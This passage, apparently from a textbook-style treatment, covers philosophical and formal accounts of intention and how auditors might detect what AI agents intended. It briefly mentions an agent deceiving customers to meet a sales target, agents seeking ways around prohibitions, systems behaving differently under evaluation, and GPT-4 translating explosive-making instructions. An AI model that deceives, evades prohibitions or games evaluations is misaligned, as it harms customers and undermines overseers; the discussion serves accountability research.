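The second test depends on a difference between intentions and desires. Bratman points out that he can want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that he can't do both. Intending to do both would be irrational, because we use intentions to coordinate what we do, and plans that can't all succeed don't help with that. The linked video games show that an effect can fail this test and still be something the agent was aiming at. The player aims at each target, and the conflict between them gives him no reason to give up on either.

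In the disk case, suppose the agent's command to delete the cache had failed. If the agent had then looked up the right permission and tried again, the deletion would have passed the first and third tests. Now suppose the deletion had worked but the reports had continued. If the agent would have done nothing to stop them, interrupting them wasn't part of its plan. Computer scientists have turned conditions like these into formal definitions for AI systems.

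These tests can go wrong when an agent has more than one way to reach its end. Russell (2018), in *Intended and Foreseen Unavoidable Consequences*, imagines a bomber who knows that a single bomb will destroy a factory and kill twenty civilians. Either effect would be enough to make the enemy give up, and she values the two equally. She might intend to win by disabling the enemy or by terrorizing it, with the same beliefs and values either way. Defenders of Bratman's approach reply that if she intends the deaths and learns that the bomb won't kill anyone, she would look for another way to kill the civilians. But if the factory is in ruins and the enemy is about to surrender, she has no reason to try again, whichever effect she was counting on. The third test therefore works only if the agent's end is still unmet. If a scheduled job had already freed enough space, our agent might not have repeated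 a failed deletion, even though the deletion had been its means.

Di Nucci asks where the difference in the two pilots' intentions comes from if both believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy. They would then have the same goal and the same beliefs. Bratman had left room for one answer, that the pilots have different options. But he also says they needn't differ in inclination, since Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school if that had been his only option.

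Di Nucci uses this against the doctrine of double effect, since it seems odd to approve of a pilot who would have done the same as the one we condemn. It is a weaker objection to the distinction between intended and foreseen effects, because two people can have different plans today even if they would have had the same plan in other circumstances. But it does mean a finding about intention covers only one occasion. Even if the agent didn't intend to interrupt the reports this time, it might do so deliberately when an interruption would help it reach a target.

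### The problem of closeness

Jonathan Bennett pointed out that Terror Bomber doesn't strictly need the children to die. He only needs the enemy to believe they are dead until the war is over. What *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) calls a "sophisticated" terror bomber could therefore describe the deaths as unintended side effects of making people appear dead.

Philippa Foot had already raised the problem with a story about explorers in a flooding cave. A fat man is stuck in the only exit, and the others can get out only by using dynamite. They might say that they intend to remove him from the opening and merely foresee his death. Foot thought this ridiculous, and most people agree. But as McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, if we count as intended only what an agent strictly needs, a rule against intended harm becomes "limitlessly permissive".

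Bratman's first and third tests give different answers here. Terror Bomber has no way of making the children seem dead except by killing them, so he works out how to kill them, and by the first test he intends their deaths. But if they somehow survived and the enemy believed they were dead, he wouldn't bomb them again, which by the third test suggests that he intends only the appearance of their deaths. The first answer seems better, because killing them is the method he chose.

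Foot's own reply was that the man's death is too close to what the explorers are aiming at for them to separate the two. FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, traces this suggestion to her and Anscombe. But it is hard to say what closeness is. If it means certainty, Strategic Bomber also intends the children's deaths, because he is certain they will die. If it means closeness in time or space, the same follows, because the school is next to the plant and both are destroyed at once. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* partly defends the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, finds no clear resolution, and mentions philosophers who can't see why a fetus's death should be intended in an abortion that saves the mother but only foreseen in a hysterectomy that does the same.

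In FitzPatrick's more precise version, what matters is whether the agent's means *cause* the harm or *constitute* it. Being in pieces is a way of being dead, so when dynamite blows a man to pieces, his death isn't a further event that the explosion might have failed to produce. By contrast, the plant could have been destroyed without the children in the school dying. This is the most useful answer for sorting effects, but it doesn't cover every case. If the explorers crush the man's chest to get past him and he dies a minute later, the crushing causes his death rather than constituting it, yet few of us would judge them differently. Being dead also doesn't constitute appearing dead, so for Bennett's bomber we still have to rely on the method he chose.

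*What Have I Done?* (Chappell 2013) rejects any theory of closeness and appeals to our shared understanding of what counts as doing a given action. Anyone who understands what it is to blow a man up knows that it includes killing him. This is plausible for familiar actions, but people may not yet share an understanding of what counts as resetting a cloud environment. For example, an engineer may assume that a reset includes erasing the data when a customer does not.

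Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem by replacing the question of whether the agent intends the harm. He asked instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further a purpose precisely through their involvement, and whether they come to harm at least partly as a result. Terror Bomber does this to the children, even if he only needs them to seem dead. Strategic Bomber doesn't, because his plan would work just as well if the school were empty.

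One objection is that Quinn's category is too broad. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to shield others is a standard example of someone who foresees his own death without intending it. But as Shelly Kagan observed, if someone else had pushed him onto the grenade, we would say that this person intended the harm as a means of saving the others. By the same reasoning, the soldier who jumps also intends it, and if so, double effect can't explain why he may jump. Quinn also admits that some of the cases he wants to condemn are arguably not cases of intentional harm. His proposal may therefore help us judge what the bomber did to the children, but it leaves open whether he intended their deaths.

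An AI agent's operator could make the same kind of excuse. If a coding agent tidies a directory by deleting the only copy of a login file, the operator might say that the agent was aiming at a tidy directory, not at the loss of the login details. A sensible reply, based on FitzPatrick's account, is that the erasure constitutes the loss, because nothing more has to happen for the details to be lost. But that makes the loss intended only if the agent knew that this was the only copy. Otherwise its action was intentional under the description "deleting the file" but not under the description "destroying the login details".

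If deleting the cache interrupts a report service, the outage is easier to separate from the deletion, because it is a further event that wouldn't have occurred if the service had kept its own copy. An auditor should therefore list as intended what the agent's plan actually involved, including whatever the agent knew its means amounted to, rather than the smallest change that would have served its purpose.

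### Effects that come about by an unplanned route

An agent can also get what it wanted by luck. Davidson describes a man who tries to kill someone by shooting him, but misses. The shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man caused the death he wanted, but we hesitate to say that he killed his victim intentionally.

The killer would pass all of Bratman's tests. He worked out how to kill the victim, would have rejected any option that protected the victim, and would have fired again if the pigs had run the other way. So we can use the tests to identify what he was aiming at, but not whether he achieved it in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as promising a further requirement, credited to Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, that the result roughly follow the agent's plan. The killer's plan did not involve pigs, so the death does not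 meet this requirement. "Roughly" is vague, but it has to be, because nobody would call the death an accident if he had aimed at the head and hit the heart.

Another of Davidson's examples is harder, because what goes wrong happens inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows he could do it by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, but he didn't let go intentionally.

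Some philosophers answer that a real action is sensitive to circumstances. A climber who was letting go on purpose would have moved his hands differently if the rope had been sticky, but this climber wouldn't have. Harry Frankfurt required that the agent guide the movement as it happens. Russell replies that this requirement is too strict for effects at a distance, because a bomber can't guide anything after releasing the bomb but still intends the factory's destruction. If we instead require the effect to come about "in the appropriate way", we have to explain what makes a way appropriate without just saying that it makes the effect intended.

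Russell proposes instead that an effect is intended only if the agent used their knowledge of how to bring it about as part of the process leading to it. This handles the pigs and the climber well, since neither man was using any such knowledge when the harm came about. It is less convincing for a beginner who throws a dart at the bullseye and hits it on the first try, because she hardly knows how to hit it but was certainly aiming to.

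Suppose that our agent mistypes its command and, instead of deleting the cache, stops another program. That program was holding open 26 GB of files that someone had already deleted, so the system releases the space. The server now has 31 GB free, which was the agent's goal. An auditor should record that the agent intended this result but reached it by accident. Stopping the program was also an accident, and we have no reason to expect the same mistake to free any space on another night.

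### Knobe's experiment

So far, the distinction between intended effects and side effects has depended only on the agent's plan and knowledge. But whether the effect is good or bad also influences how people judge such cases.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a short story. In the first, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new program will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the program, and the environment is harmed. The second version is the same except that "harm" becomes "help". Each person then said whether the chairman had harmed, or helped, the environment intentionally.

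A second experiment, with 42 people, used a war story with the same structure. A lieutenant sends a squad to take a hill and cares only about taking it. His order moves the soldiers into the line of fire in one version and out of it in the other.

| Story | Said the bad effect was intentional | Said the good effect was intentional |
|---|---|---|
| Chairman | 82% | 23% |
| Lieutenant | 77% | 30% |

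The effect was neither an end nor a means in either version. Yet most people called it intentional when it was bad, but not when it was good. On a scale from 0 to 6, they gave an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good. People who gave more praise or blame were more likely to call the effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Knobe suggested that the difference between blame and praise may explain why people call bad effects intentional more often than good ones.

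These were small samples from one city, but Many Labs 2, an international project that repeated well-known psychology experiments, found the same asymmetry in 2018 with thousands of people.

Researchers agree less about the explanation. Feltz, in *The Knobe Effect*, divides the proposals into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that don't. Knobe's belongs to the first group, since he thinks moral considerations help determine when we call an action intentional. Fred Adams and Annie Steadman proposed instead that people say "intentionally" to convey blame, and that saying the chairman did *not* harm the environment intentionally would sound like an excuse. In his reply, Knobe notes that they don't dispute his finding about how people talk.

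*The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on morality. People may see the harm as a cost the chairman accepts in return for profit, and think that we incur costs intentionally. In one of Machery's own stories, a man orders a large drink and learns that it costs a dollar more than it used to. In another, he learns that it comes with a free commemorative cup. He doesn't care about the extra dollar or the cup. People were more willing to say he paid the extra dollar intentionally than that he got the cup intentionally, although nobody thinks paying a dollar is immoral.

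All of these explanations imply a similar danger for auditors. They usually investigate because something has gone wrong, which is when people are readiest to call a side effect intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how this can distort judgments about a runaway trolley. When someone diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, we may be inclined to say he intended the death if he did it to save a rare wildflower, but we call the death a side effect if he did it to save five people. The death contributes nothing to his plan in either case. Our view of whether he should have diverted the trolley has affected our description of what he intended.

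Knobe asked people about the word "intentionally" and didn't study auditors judging software, so we don't know how large the bias would be in an audit. Bratman thinks our concern with responsibility can properly influence what we call intentional, but shouldn't change our account of what the agent was planning. An auditor may therefore be able to reduce the bias by leaving out the word "intentionally" and asking whether stopping the reports helped the agent to free the space. It also helps to imagine the opposite outcome. If the same commands and reasoning text had made the reports run faster for 40 minutes, hardly anyone would say the agent had been trying to speed them up.

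## Tests of intent for AI systems

Bratman's tests for intention depend on what an agent would have done if things had gone differently. Computer scientists have turned this idea into definitions we can calculate with if we have a causal model of the situation and numbers for what the agent believes and values. We don't have those numbers for a real AI agent, so researchers have also tried to detect intentions from behavior alone.

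### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start with a structural causal model, the kind we used to decide whether the agent caused the cache to be gone. They add the probability that the agent assigns to each way the world might be, and a *utility function*, which gives each complete outcome a number for how much the agent values it. An action's expected utility is the average of the numbers for its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They assume that agents choose the action with the highest expected utility.

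On one account, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no alternative with a higher expected utility. In a well-known case, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so agitated by the thought that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The account correctly implies that he didn't intend to hit the pedestrian, because given what he believed, he would have preferred not to. But the account is too strict for agents that choose badly. If an AI agent compares two folders carelessly and deletes the one that its own values favored keeping, it still meant to delete that folder.

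To define what an agent intends to *affect*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example in which Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. Rufus stands between Louis and an inheritance, and Louis gains only from Rufus's death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb, but he would still plant it if it made no difference to Sibella. He therefore intends to affect whether Rufus dies, but not whether Sibella does.

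In symbols, let $EU(a)$ be the expected utility of action $a$. Let $EU(a'; X_a)$ be the expected utility of an alternative $a'$ when we force the variables in $X$ to take the values that $a$ would have given them. The agent intends to affect $O$ by doing $a$ if there is a set of variables $X$ that includes $O$ and meets two conditions:

1. **With $X$ settled, an alternative is at least as good.** $EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a'; X_a)$, where the *reference set* $REF(a)$ contains the alternatives we are comparing with $a$.
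2. **Nothing in $X$ is superfluous.** No smaller selection of the variables in $X$ meets the first condition.

The test must consider sets of outcomes because an agent may have several reasons to act. Louis, for example, might gain 50 units of utility from Rufus's death and another 50 from Sibella's. If only one of them would die regardless of what he did, he would still have a reason to plant the bomb. He would lose that reason only if both would die regardless, so he intends to affect both outcomes.

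Finally, an agent intends a particular *outcome* if it intends to affect the relevant variable, considers that outcome possible, and expects no other possible value of the variable to be better. A doctor who removes part of a cancer patient's lung intends to affect whether the patient lives. Survival is the better outcome, so the doctor intends it, even if the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that when success is unlikely, "hopes" is often a better word than "intends".

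Which effects an agent intended can depend on the reference set, the alternatives its action is compared with. Suppose a man values earning \$1,000 at 5, impressing his girlfriend at 3 and pleasing his parents at 2, and working costs him 1. One job would earn the money and impress his girlfriend, and another would earn the same money and please his parents. He takes the first. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

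Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives we compare with an action should include the one society regards as moral. In their example, someone saves one person when he could have saved two others. Saving the two would have ruined his new shoes. If we compare what he did only with doing nothing, he intended to save the person. If we also compare it with saving the other two, he intended to protect his shoes as well. This result is sensible, but it means that our view of what someone ought to have done can influence what we conclude he intended, as in Knobe's experiments. An auditor should therefore state the alternatives along with the finding.

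### Guaranteeing the outcome under an alternative

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on this work. In its simplest definition, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it, too, was guaranteed to cause that outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them.

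They found two faults in the earlier definition of intending an outcome, and illustrated both with a video app whose algorithm gets a reward when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the algorithm but one it can't influence. The earlier definition wrongly implies that the algorithm intends this outcome, because it is the best one, and that it doesn't intend the user to watch while awake, even though it chose its recommendations for that purpose.

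Ward and colleagues therefore apply the test to outcomes in particular *settings*, meaning particular ways in which chance might turn out. Their full definition has three conditions:

1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes, and each of these has its own set of settings. The actual setting is among those for the outcome in question.
2. If we guarantee each of these outcomes in its settings, some alternative is at least as good for the agent as what it did.
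3. We can't leave out any of the outcomes or settings without making the second condition false.

They illustrate this with Hal Ashton's example of a robot surgeon. A patient with a brain tumour will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The robot operates and the patient dies. Suppose surgery succeeds one time in ten and the robot values survival at 1 and death at 0. Operating is then worth 0.1 and withholding surgery is worth 0. If we guarantee that the patient also dies without surgery, withholding it is still worth 0, less than operating, so the robot didn't intend the death. If we instead guarantee survival without surgery in the settings where the operation would have worked, withholding it is worth 0.1, the same as operating, so in those settings the robot intentionally causes the patient to survive.

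The calculation uses the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues show this with the case of the uncle, in which the driver's model contains an uncle and a pedestrian but doesn't represent them as the same person. Similarly, an AI agent whose model has no link between a cache and a report service can't have intended to stop the reports by deleting the cache.

Ward and colleagues prove that whenever an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model, and that an agent can't intentionally cause something that would happen whatever it did. So in the cleaner variant, an agent that knew another program would delete the cache at 03:00 couldn't have intended the cache to be gone at 04:00.

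That may sound wrong, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reach a different verdict on a similar case from Harry Frankfurt. Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They hold that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black was certain to succeed. But if Jones was sure that Smith would die anyway, he must have had another reason to poison him, such as wanting him to die sooner. Under Ward and colleagues' test, that could be what he intended. An agent that knows about the cleaner may likewise intend the cache to be gone by 02:30.

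### The disk case

Suppose the agent's value is 1 if at least 30 GB is free at 03:00 and 0 otherwise. Deleting the cache leaves 39 GB free, so its value is 1. The alternative, deleting 10 GB of downloads, leaves only 23 GB free, including the 8 GB that the scheduled job frees, so its value is 0. We then guarantee one outcome at a time under the alternative.

| Guaranteed if the agent deletes the downloads | Free space at 03:00 | Value | Was this outcome intended? |
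|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 GB | 0 | |
| At least 30 GB is free | At least 30 GB | 1 | Yes |
| The cache is gone | 49 GB | 1 | Yes |
| The reports fail | 23 GB | 0 | No |

Guaranteeing the target makes the alternative as good as deleting the cache, so the agent intended to reach the target. For the last row, if some other fault stopped the reports for 40 minutes, the disk would still be short of space and the alternative would still be worse, so the agent didn't intend the reports to fail. The third row shows that the test also identifies means, because deleting the downloads would be good enough if the cache were going to disappear anyway.

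These answers don't depend on whether the agent knew the reports would fail. Suppose it knew and disliked the failure, so that a failure subtracts 0.2 from the value. Deleting the cache is now worth 0.8. The alternative is worth 1 if we guarantee the target and −0.2 if we guarantee the failure, so both answers stay the same.

### Closeness

Formal definitions don't remove the problem of closeness, which is how to separate an intended means from a harm that is almost the same thing. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. In their model, the person who diverts the trolley intends the hit but not the death if the two are separate variables, but intends the death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate if the person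 can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The rule we used for actual causes gives some guidance. Under that rule, two things get separate variables if one could happen without the other. People sometimes survive being hit by a trolley, so the hit and the death need two variables. Nobody survives being blown to pieces, so when Foot's explorers blow up the man in the cave, one variable covers both that and his death. If they crush his chest instead, the crushing and the death need separate variables, and the death counts as unintended, as it did on FitzPatrick's account.

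The test does better with Bennett's bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead. Being dead differs from seeming dead, so each needs its own variable. But in the bomber's plan, the children seem dead because they are dead. If we guarantee their deaths under an alternative in which he doesn't bomb the school, the enemy still sees dead children and gives up. That makes the alternative as good for him, so he intended the deaths. On the loop track, guaranteeing the man's death without diverting the trolley does nothing to stop it, so the test doesn't count his death as intended. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that an agent intends an outcome only if the causal model contains a path from the agent's decision, through that outcome, to something the agent values.

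The test can also fail to count an agent's goal as intended. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner credit to Sander Beckers, a student studies to get good grades, which will get her a job. She values each at 10 and studying at −1. Guaranteeing the grades is enough to remove her reason to study, because the job follows from them. Guaranteeing the job as well is superfluous, so under the test she doesn't intend to get it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment, which separates what she values about the grades from the grades themselves. Ward and colleagues keep the rule against superfluous outcomes, so their definition seems to need the same change.

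### Indifference and welcome side effects

An agent can't have intended an outcome if it cares about neither the outcome nor anything the outcome leads to. By this test, the chairman in Knobe's story didn't intend to harm the environment.

Indifference between *actions* is more of a problem. Suppose the server also had an old 26 GB archive, and deleting it would have been just as good for the agent as deleting the cache. If we compare deleting the cache only with deleting the archive, the alternative is already as good without our guaranteeing any outcome. Every outcome is then superfluous, so the test implies that the agent intended nothing. Comparing the cache deletion with doing nothing, which would have left 13 GB free, avoids this problem. But an auditor who always compares an action with the next best option will sometimes conclude that an agent that acted deliberately had no aim.

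If the agent welcomes the failure of the reports, and this adds 0.2 to the value, deleting the cache is worth 1.2. The alternative is worth 1 if only the target is guaranteed and 0.2 if only the failure is. It matches the value of deleting the cache only when both are guaranteed, so the agent intended both. Rozeboom would disagree, since the woman in his example would welcome distracting her supervisor but doesn't ask for the holiday for that reason.

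The definition is partly justified here, because an agent that really maximized this value would take further steps to stop the reports if they kept running. But the verdict depends on the exact costs. If deleting the cache also cost the agent 0.2 more than deleting the downloads, perhaps because it took longer, guaranteeing the target alone would be enough, and the failure would no longer count as intended.

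### Agents whose values are unknown

All these calculations used values we made up. For agents whose values we don't know, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioral test. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test gives the same answers as their main definition if the agent always chooses the best policy, however we change its environment, and changes its policy only when doing so brings a strictly better result.

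Ward and colleagues apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for going there. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, did change course. According to the test, only this second agent intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that a full test would have to check every combination of outcomes that includes the coin, which isn't feasible.

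Researchers also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana first but went on when the user mentioned an apple instead, so it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the outcome changed its behavior, so according to the test, GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognized what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, in which case the test is wrong. They also suggest that it may have recognized this from the start and given more weight to avoiding harm once the user was explicit, in which case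 the test may be right.

Either way, the added sentence both guaranteed an outcome and gave the model information. The same could happen in the disk case. If we told an agent that the reports had already stopped and it then left the cache alone, it might have wanted to stop them, or hearing of an outage might have made it cautious.

Ward and colleagues recognize that the behavioral test also applies to very simple systems. The scheduled job deletes old logs at 02:30 whatever the state of the disk, so it doesn't intend to free space. If it were rewritten to run only when less than 10 GB was free, guaranteeing that space would stop it from running, so it would pass the test. They reply that the better a system fits the description of a rational agent, the more appropriate it is to attribute intentions to the system in this way.

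### Scoring a policy against the best and worst

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, measures how close an agent comes to doing everything it could to reach a goal. His method needs the agent's policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and a model of the environment with its probabilities. Let $P_\pi$ be the probability of reaching the goal from a given state if the agent follows its policy, and let $P_{\max}$ and $P_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could achieve. Then

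$$\text{agency} = P_{\max} - P_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{intention quotient} = \frac{P_\pi - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

If the agent's choices hardly affect whether it reaches the goal, its agency is low and a high quotient is weak evidence of intent. To score a whole sequence of states, Cano Córdoba averages the quotients, giving more weight to states where the agent has more agency.

He tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crossing. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and a puddle makes the road slippery. If agency was at least 0.5, he counted an average quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian, and one of at most 0.25 as evidence that it wasn't. For the recorded accident, the quotient was 0.73 and agency only 0.18, so he could draw no conclusion.

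He then generated variations in which the road was more or less slippery, the pedestrian was more or less likely to step in front of the car, and the truck was or wasn't in the way. The car and pedestrian went through the same sequence of positions and speeds in each variation. After 20 of these, the average quotient was 0.84 and agency had reached 0.50, which was enough to conclude that the car showed evidence of intending the collision. He also compared three drivers:

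| Driver | Scenarios analyzed | Intention quotient | Agency | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intent |
| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of no intent |

These results show that the measure can identify intentions that a programmer built into a policy. Cano Córdoba wrote the three policies by hand and describes his thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary. He didn't test whether the scores match people's judgments of intent, and he didn't apply the method to a policy that an AI system had learned.

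A high quotient also doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect. In the disk case, deleting the cache gives the agent its best chance of reaching 30 GB but also guarantees that the reports will fail. If the agent could have kept the reports running by leaving the cache alone, its quotient for stopping them is 1. An auditor would have to examine situations where the agent could free enough space without stopping the reports. If it still deleted the cache in those situations, the case for intent would be much stronger.

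Cano Córdoba mentions a related limitation of his measure. If a self-driving car misreads speed-limit signs of 30 as 80, it may seem to speed intentionally in slow zones, although it is only trying to drive at the limit. He thinks the result is still useful for accountability, because other road users face the same danger either way. But the danger isn't a reason to call the speeding intentional, and the result would mislead an engineer who had to repair the car.

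### What behavior leaves open

We can fail to learn an agent's beliefs and aims from its behaviour, however long we watch it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, even under generous assumptions: the agent always chooses what it believes is best, it is right about the effects of each choice in the environment where we observe it, and we can see how well each choice turns out.

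In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also influences the results. We then want to know which treatment it would choose for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have of the world. Both fit everything we have observed, but the average results they imply for the new patients are different:

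| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Observed patients, on either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

An AI with the first model would give the new patients treatment B, and one with the second would give them treatment A. We can't tell from the AI's record which model it has.

Bellot and colleagues also prove when such a record lets us rule out a choice. In the simplest case, we look at the observed patients whose blood pressure was already at the level in question, who here were two out of every five. With treatment B, all of them did well, so its average for the new patients is at least 0.4, even if everyone else would do badly. With treatment A, half of them did well, so its average is at most 0.8, if everyone else would do well. B's worst case isn't better than A's best case,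 so we can't rule out A, and by the same method we can't rule out B. If most of the observed patients had already been at that blood pressure, we would know more and might have been able to rule one out. The condition is exact, so no better analysis of the same record would help.

This doesn't conflict with the behavioral test, in which we change the environment and watch how the agent responds. The proof concerns what we can infer about the agent's behavior in a changed environment without making the change. We therefore can't infer from an agent's good record on one company's servers what it would choose on a server where, for example, the caches hold the only copy of some data.

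### Scoring a system's capacity for intention

A more recent proposal is to score the system as a whole. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, describe a Functional Intentionality Test, which is meant to measure whether a system behaves like something with intentions, and involves no claim that it is conscious. Evaluators give the system 0 to 4 points on each of five dimensions:

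- **Purpose:** does it keep to a stable goal when someone tries to redirect it?
- **Foresight:** does it anticipate the consequences of its actions?
- **Volition:** does it start tasks that nobody prompted?
- **Temporal commitment:** does it carry on with a plan after an interruption?
- **Coherence:** do its explanations match its actions?

The average of the five scores determines the system's level, from level 0 for an average below 1 to level 4 for an average of 3.6 or more. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical system that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3.0, which is level 3. They recommend more supervision at higher levels. They also suggest designing systems to score lower, for example by giving them less memory or limiting how far ahead they plan.

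They haven't yet run the test on real systems. They call it a measurement proposal, leave open whether different evaluators would agree, and warn that a system might behave differently while being evaluated. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to describe and measure agents, has already adopted their definition of intentionality and their scale for purpose.

Even a reliable score would not show whether a system intended a particular effect, since a system at level 4 can still have accidents. Because the score is an average, a system with no foresight and full marks on everything else would still score 3.2, which is level 3. The separate foresight score would be more useful to an auditor. A system with 2 points for foresight identifies the immediate outcomes of its actions, and one with 3 also anticipates delayed or indirect ones. In the disk case, the first would probably expect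 the deletion to free space but might not expect the reports to fail. Limiting how far ahead an agent plans could therefore turn foreseen side effects into accidents without making them less frequent.

### Doing without intent

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should treat AI systems as agents that create risks but have no intentions, and apply objective standards to them. An objective standard concerns whether conduct was reasonable, whatever the actor had in mind.

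The problems with the tests of intent support this view. Their results depend on which variables and alternatives we choose, and on beliefs and values that we may not be able to find out. In the disk case, a court could instead ask whether a careful administrator would have checked what was using a 26 GB cache before deleting it, and answer from evidence about normal practice.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also move towards an objective standard when they define blameworthiness, which they keep separate from intention. A drunk driver may honestly believe that an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read its warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would not calculate blame from either person's own probabilities. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings.

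Objective standards could also fill a gap in liability. Chiappetta and Mahari fear that nobody will be liable when harm results from a chain of actions that no person chose or expected. The developer may not have had the state of mind that the law requires, the user may have been too far removed from the decisions, and the system itself can't bear legal duties. If liability depended on whether the developer or user had taken reasonable care, a court wouldn't need to find a guilty mind.

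One objection is that the law has reasons for treating intentional wrongs differently. Fraud, for instance, requires an intention to deceive. If someone uses an agent to commit fraud, that person's intention meets that requirement. The case is harder when an agent deceives customers to meet a sales target and nobody at the company wanted it to. Calling this a failure of reasonable care seems fair to the company, but it omits the fact that the agent used deception as a means of meeting its target.

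That omission matters most when deciding how to repair a system. Two of Cano Córdoba's drivers are dangerous, and a court might well find both unreasonable. But warning a driver that a pedestrian is near could help only if the driver isn't trying to hit one, and a driver waiting for a chance to do so could use the warning to find a target.

An agent's usual aims also affect what counts as reasonable care. A company that has seen its agent look for ways around a prohibition can no longer reasonably rely on that prohibition to protect a database. A court could accept this under an objective standard without deciding whether the agent has intentions in the full sense, because it would use the agent's past behavior only as evidence of risk.

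## Finding out what an agent changed

A court has to know what an agent changed, even if it doesn't ask what the agent intended. An auditor can use three kinds of evidence to find out, but each is incomplete.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The system's state before and after | Which things differ | Who changed them, and any change that someone reversed in between |
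| The agent's requests and the responses | What the agent asked for and what the system replied | What state the system ended up in |
| A rerun with one action left out | Whether an outcome depends on that action | What happened on the original occasion, if the rerun differs in other ways too |

### Comparing states

In the disk case, snapshots of the server at 01:00 and 03:00 would show that the cache and the old logs were gone, but not that the scheduled job had deleted the logs. They also would not show the interruption to the reports if the service was running again by 03:00.

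Testers don't have to work out who made a change if they control everything else in the system. Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, tested agents on three business platforms: ServiceNow for IT support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for business administration. They restored the platform to a fixed snapshot before each task, and a program checked its state before and after the agent's work. Without the first check, an agent that did nothing would pass whenever the requested record already existed. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) reports tests on AutomationBench, a set of simulated office tasks, where a model also can't score by doing nothing.

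Bechard and colleagues used programs that checked only for the requested state, so an agent that created the right record but damaged another would pass. They mention two benchmarks that check for more. One of them, AppWorld (Trivedi and colleagues, 2024), simulates nine apps and checks for both the intended changes and unintended side effects.

*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) grades only the final state of the simulated apps. Each of its two published examples lists things that must be true at the end and things that must not. Shepard and Salimans added the prohibitions to stop agents from succeeding by brute force, for example by emailing everyone in a company instead of the one intended recipient.

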